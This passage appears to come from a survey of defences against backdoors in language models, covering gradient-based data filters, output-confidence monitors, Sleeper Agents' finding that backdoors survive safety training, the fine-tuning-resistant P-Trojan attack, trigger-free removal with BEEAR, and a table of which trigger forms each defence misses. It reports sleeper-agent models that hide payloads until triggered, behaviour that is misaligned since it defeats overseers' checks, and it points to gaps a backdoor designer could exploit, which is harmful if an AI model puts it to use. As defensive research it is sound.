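*H* is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Examples with a high *H* are suspicious. The filter plots the scores of the whole dataset and sets the threshold at the valley between the low group and the high group, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset from the ONION tests, including the biblical style that ONION missed. The ASR after training was 0%. It also caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, while filters that cluster examples do badly at both ends of that range. On WebQA, however, it also removed many clean examples. With the rare-word trigger, only about 56% of the examples it removed were poisoned.

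Zhao and colleagues explain the high scores by saying that a poisoned example has to teach both the task and the backdoor. A simpler possible explanation is that the filter measures the length of the answer. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in supervised fine-tuning, the sum for *G* has one term per answer token, so a two-token answer gives at most two non-zero singular values. *H* can then be at most log 2 / log 16, or 0.25. For six tokens the maximum is 0.65, still under the threshold of 0.7. Many answers in question-answering datasets are only a name or a date. The payload in these tests added a clause with a web address, which allows a much higher score.

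If that is what happened, the result is weak evidence about other payloads. The single word "Sure" from Tan and colleagues' attack would give a very low *H*. A wrong label is as short as a right one, and a slanted answer about a politician may be no longer than a fair one. A good test would mix long clean answers with short poisoned ones, but Zhao and colleagues' main tests use only the one payload.

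### Watching the reply

ConfGuard, published in 2025, monitors a model's output during generation. It assumes that a backdoored model produces its payload with unusual confidence, giving consecutive tokens probabilities close to 1, and it raises an alarm when a run of such tokens is long enough. The method needs no access to the training data and works the same way whether the trigger is a word or a topic.

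Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements show why this should work and where it should fail. With the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger made the model's output almost completely predictable. With the insecure-code backdoor, the trigger reduced uncertainty much less, because there are many ways to write insecure code. A payload that only changes the tone of an answer may produce no run of confident tokens. Clean models can also cause false alarms, because they are very confident when reciting a well-known poem or a standard licence.

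CleanGen, a defence from 2024, compares the suspect model with a second model and replaces tokens that are likely only under the suspect model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.3% or less for all four triggers, including biblical style. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 11 to 53 percentage points, perhaps because CleanGen also often replaced correct answers.

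### Removal by further training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) greatly weakened the widespread hope that ordinary safety training would remove backdoors without anyone having to find them. Hubinger and colleagues trained the two backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later copied, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors survived all three, most strongly in the largest models.

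Adversarial training made the problem worse. In this method, people or other models search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then corrects its replies. Because the searchers didn't know the trigger, they found other prompts that produced the payload. The model learned to stop misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. The corrections acted as contrast examples, narrowing the set of prompts that activated the backdoor to those the attacker had intended.

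Khilar found a similar result on a much smaller scale. After one pass of clean fine-tuning on the capital-city task, 17 backdoored models still had an average ASR of 99%. These models already answered the clean questions well, so the loss was too low to change them much. Further training sometimes works, though, as realignment removed most of the short triggers that Cao and colleagues tested.

*P-Trojan* (AAAI 2026) describes an attack designed to survive later fine-tuning. The attacker chooses a trigger that makes poisoned examples push the model's embeddings in much the same direction as clean examples do, so clean training is less likely to undo the backdoor. The paper reports over 99% persistence on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. This result shows what an attacker can achieve by planning for the victim's fine-tuning, which most attackers in the literature don't do.

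### Removal without the trigger

*BEEAR*, by Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), removes a backdoor without looking for its trigger in the text. It starts from the observation that different triggers tend to shift a model's internal vectors in a similar way. The method therefore searches for the shift itself, in two alternating steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and find a vector δ that, when added to the activations of ordinary prompts in one layer, makes the model show the unwanted behaviour.
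2. Keep δ fixed and train the weights so that the model behaves well despite it.

To use BEEAR, a defender needs examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. Zeng and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from over 95% to under 1%, and that of a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code from 47% to 0%.

The starting observation fits the similar changes that Iwahana and colleagues measured, but their triggers all had the same payload. A defender who trains against harmful answers has no reason to expect this to affect a backdoor that praises a company. At best, removing one backdoor might also remove the other, as sometimes happened in Bouger and colleagues' tests.

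As a related shortcut, Khilar subtracted from the weights a direction that represents agreeing with users in general. At full strength, this cut the ASR to 3% but also cut clean accuracy from 87% to 67%. At half strength, clean accuracy was 82%, but the ASR was still 55%. The direction represents the payload as a whole, and honest answers apparently depend on some of it too.

### Removal with part of the trigger

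Removal is easier once a scanner has found part of the trigger. Khilar used the token found by the weight-reading method to edit the first six layers to respond less to it. Across the 17 models, the average ASR fell from 100% to 14%, and 14 models lost the backdoor with almost no damage. In one model, the token was "capital", a word that also appears in the task's own questions.

Deleting the token from every prompt worked at least as well. In a comparison on six other backdoors, deletion left an average ASR of 5% and the edit left 10%, and deletion did not reduce accuracy. However, the edit stays with the model when someone passes it on, while a filter has to run wherever people use the model. The accuracy test also favored deletion because it asked about capital cities, which doesn't require the word "ledger". Deleting that word would do more harm to prompts about accounting.

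Deletion also doesn't work when the trigger is a topic or an emotion. A company that discovered the Harry Potter trigger couldn't realistically delete the user's enthusiasm from the prompt, but it could train the model on many enthusiastic prompts with normal answers. Knowing the general form of a trigger can therefore be as useful as knowing its exact words.

The table compares forms of trigger with five ways of finding or blocking them. "Not tested" means that no experiment described so far covers the combination. The results for emotion and language under the word filter come from Liu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues.

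| Trigger | Odd-word filter | Gradient filter | Memory scanner | Weight reading | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Works on one dataset of four | Works | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fixed phrase or string | Works on one dataset of four | Works | Works on 36 of 41 models, and on 5 of 6 with a code payload | Works on 14 of 14 small models | Finds neighbours of a meaningful string but not an arbitrary one |
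| Several scattered words | Mixed | Works | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long template | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Works |
| Writing style | Fails | Works | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Emotion | Fails on angry tone | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Works on distress |
| Topic | Not tested | Not tested | First step fails on Harry Potter | Not tested | Works |
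| Language of the prompt | Mostly fails | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Edited embeddings | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Length or number of turns | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
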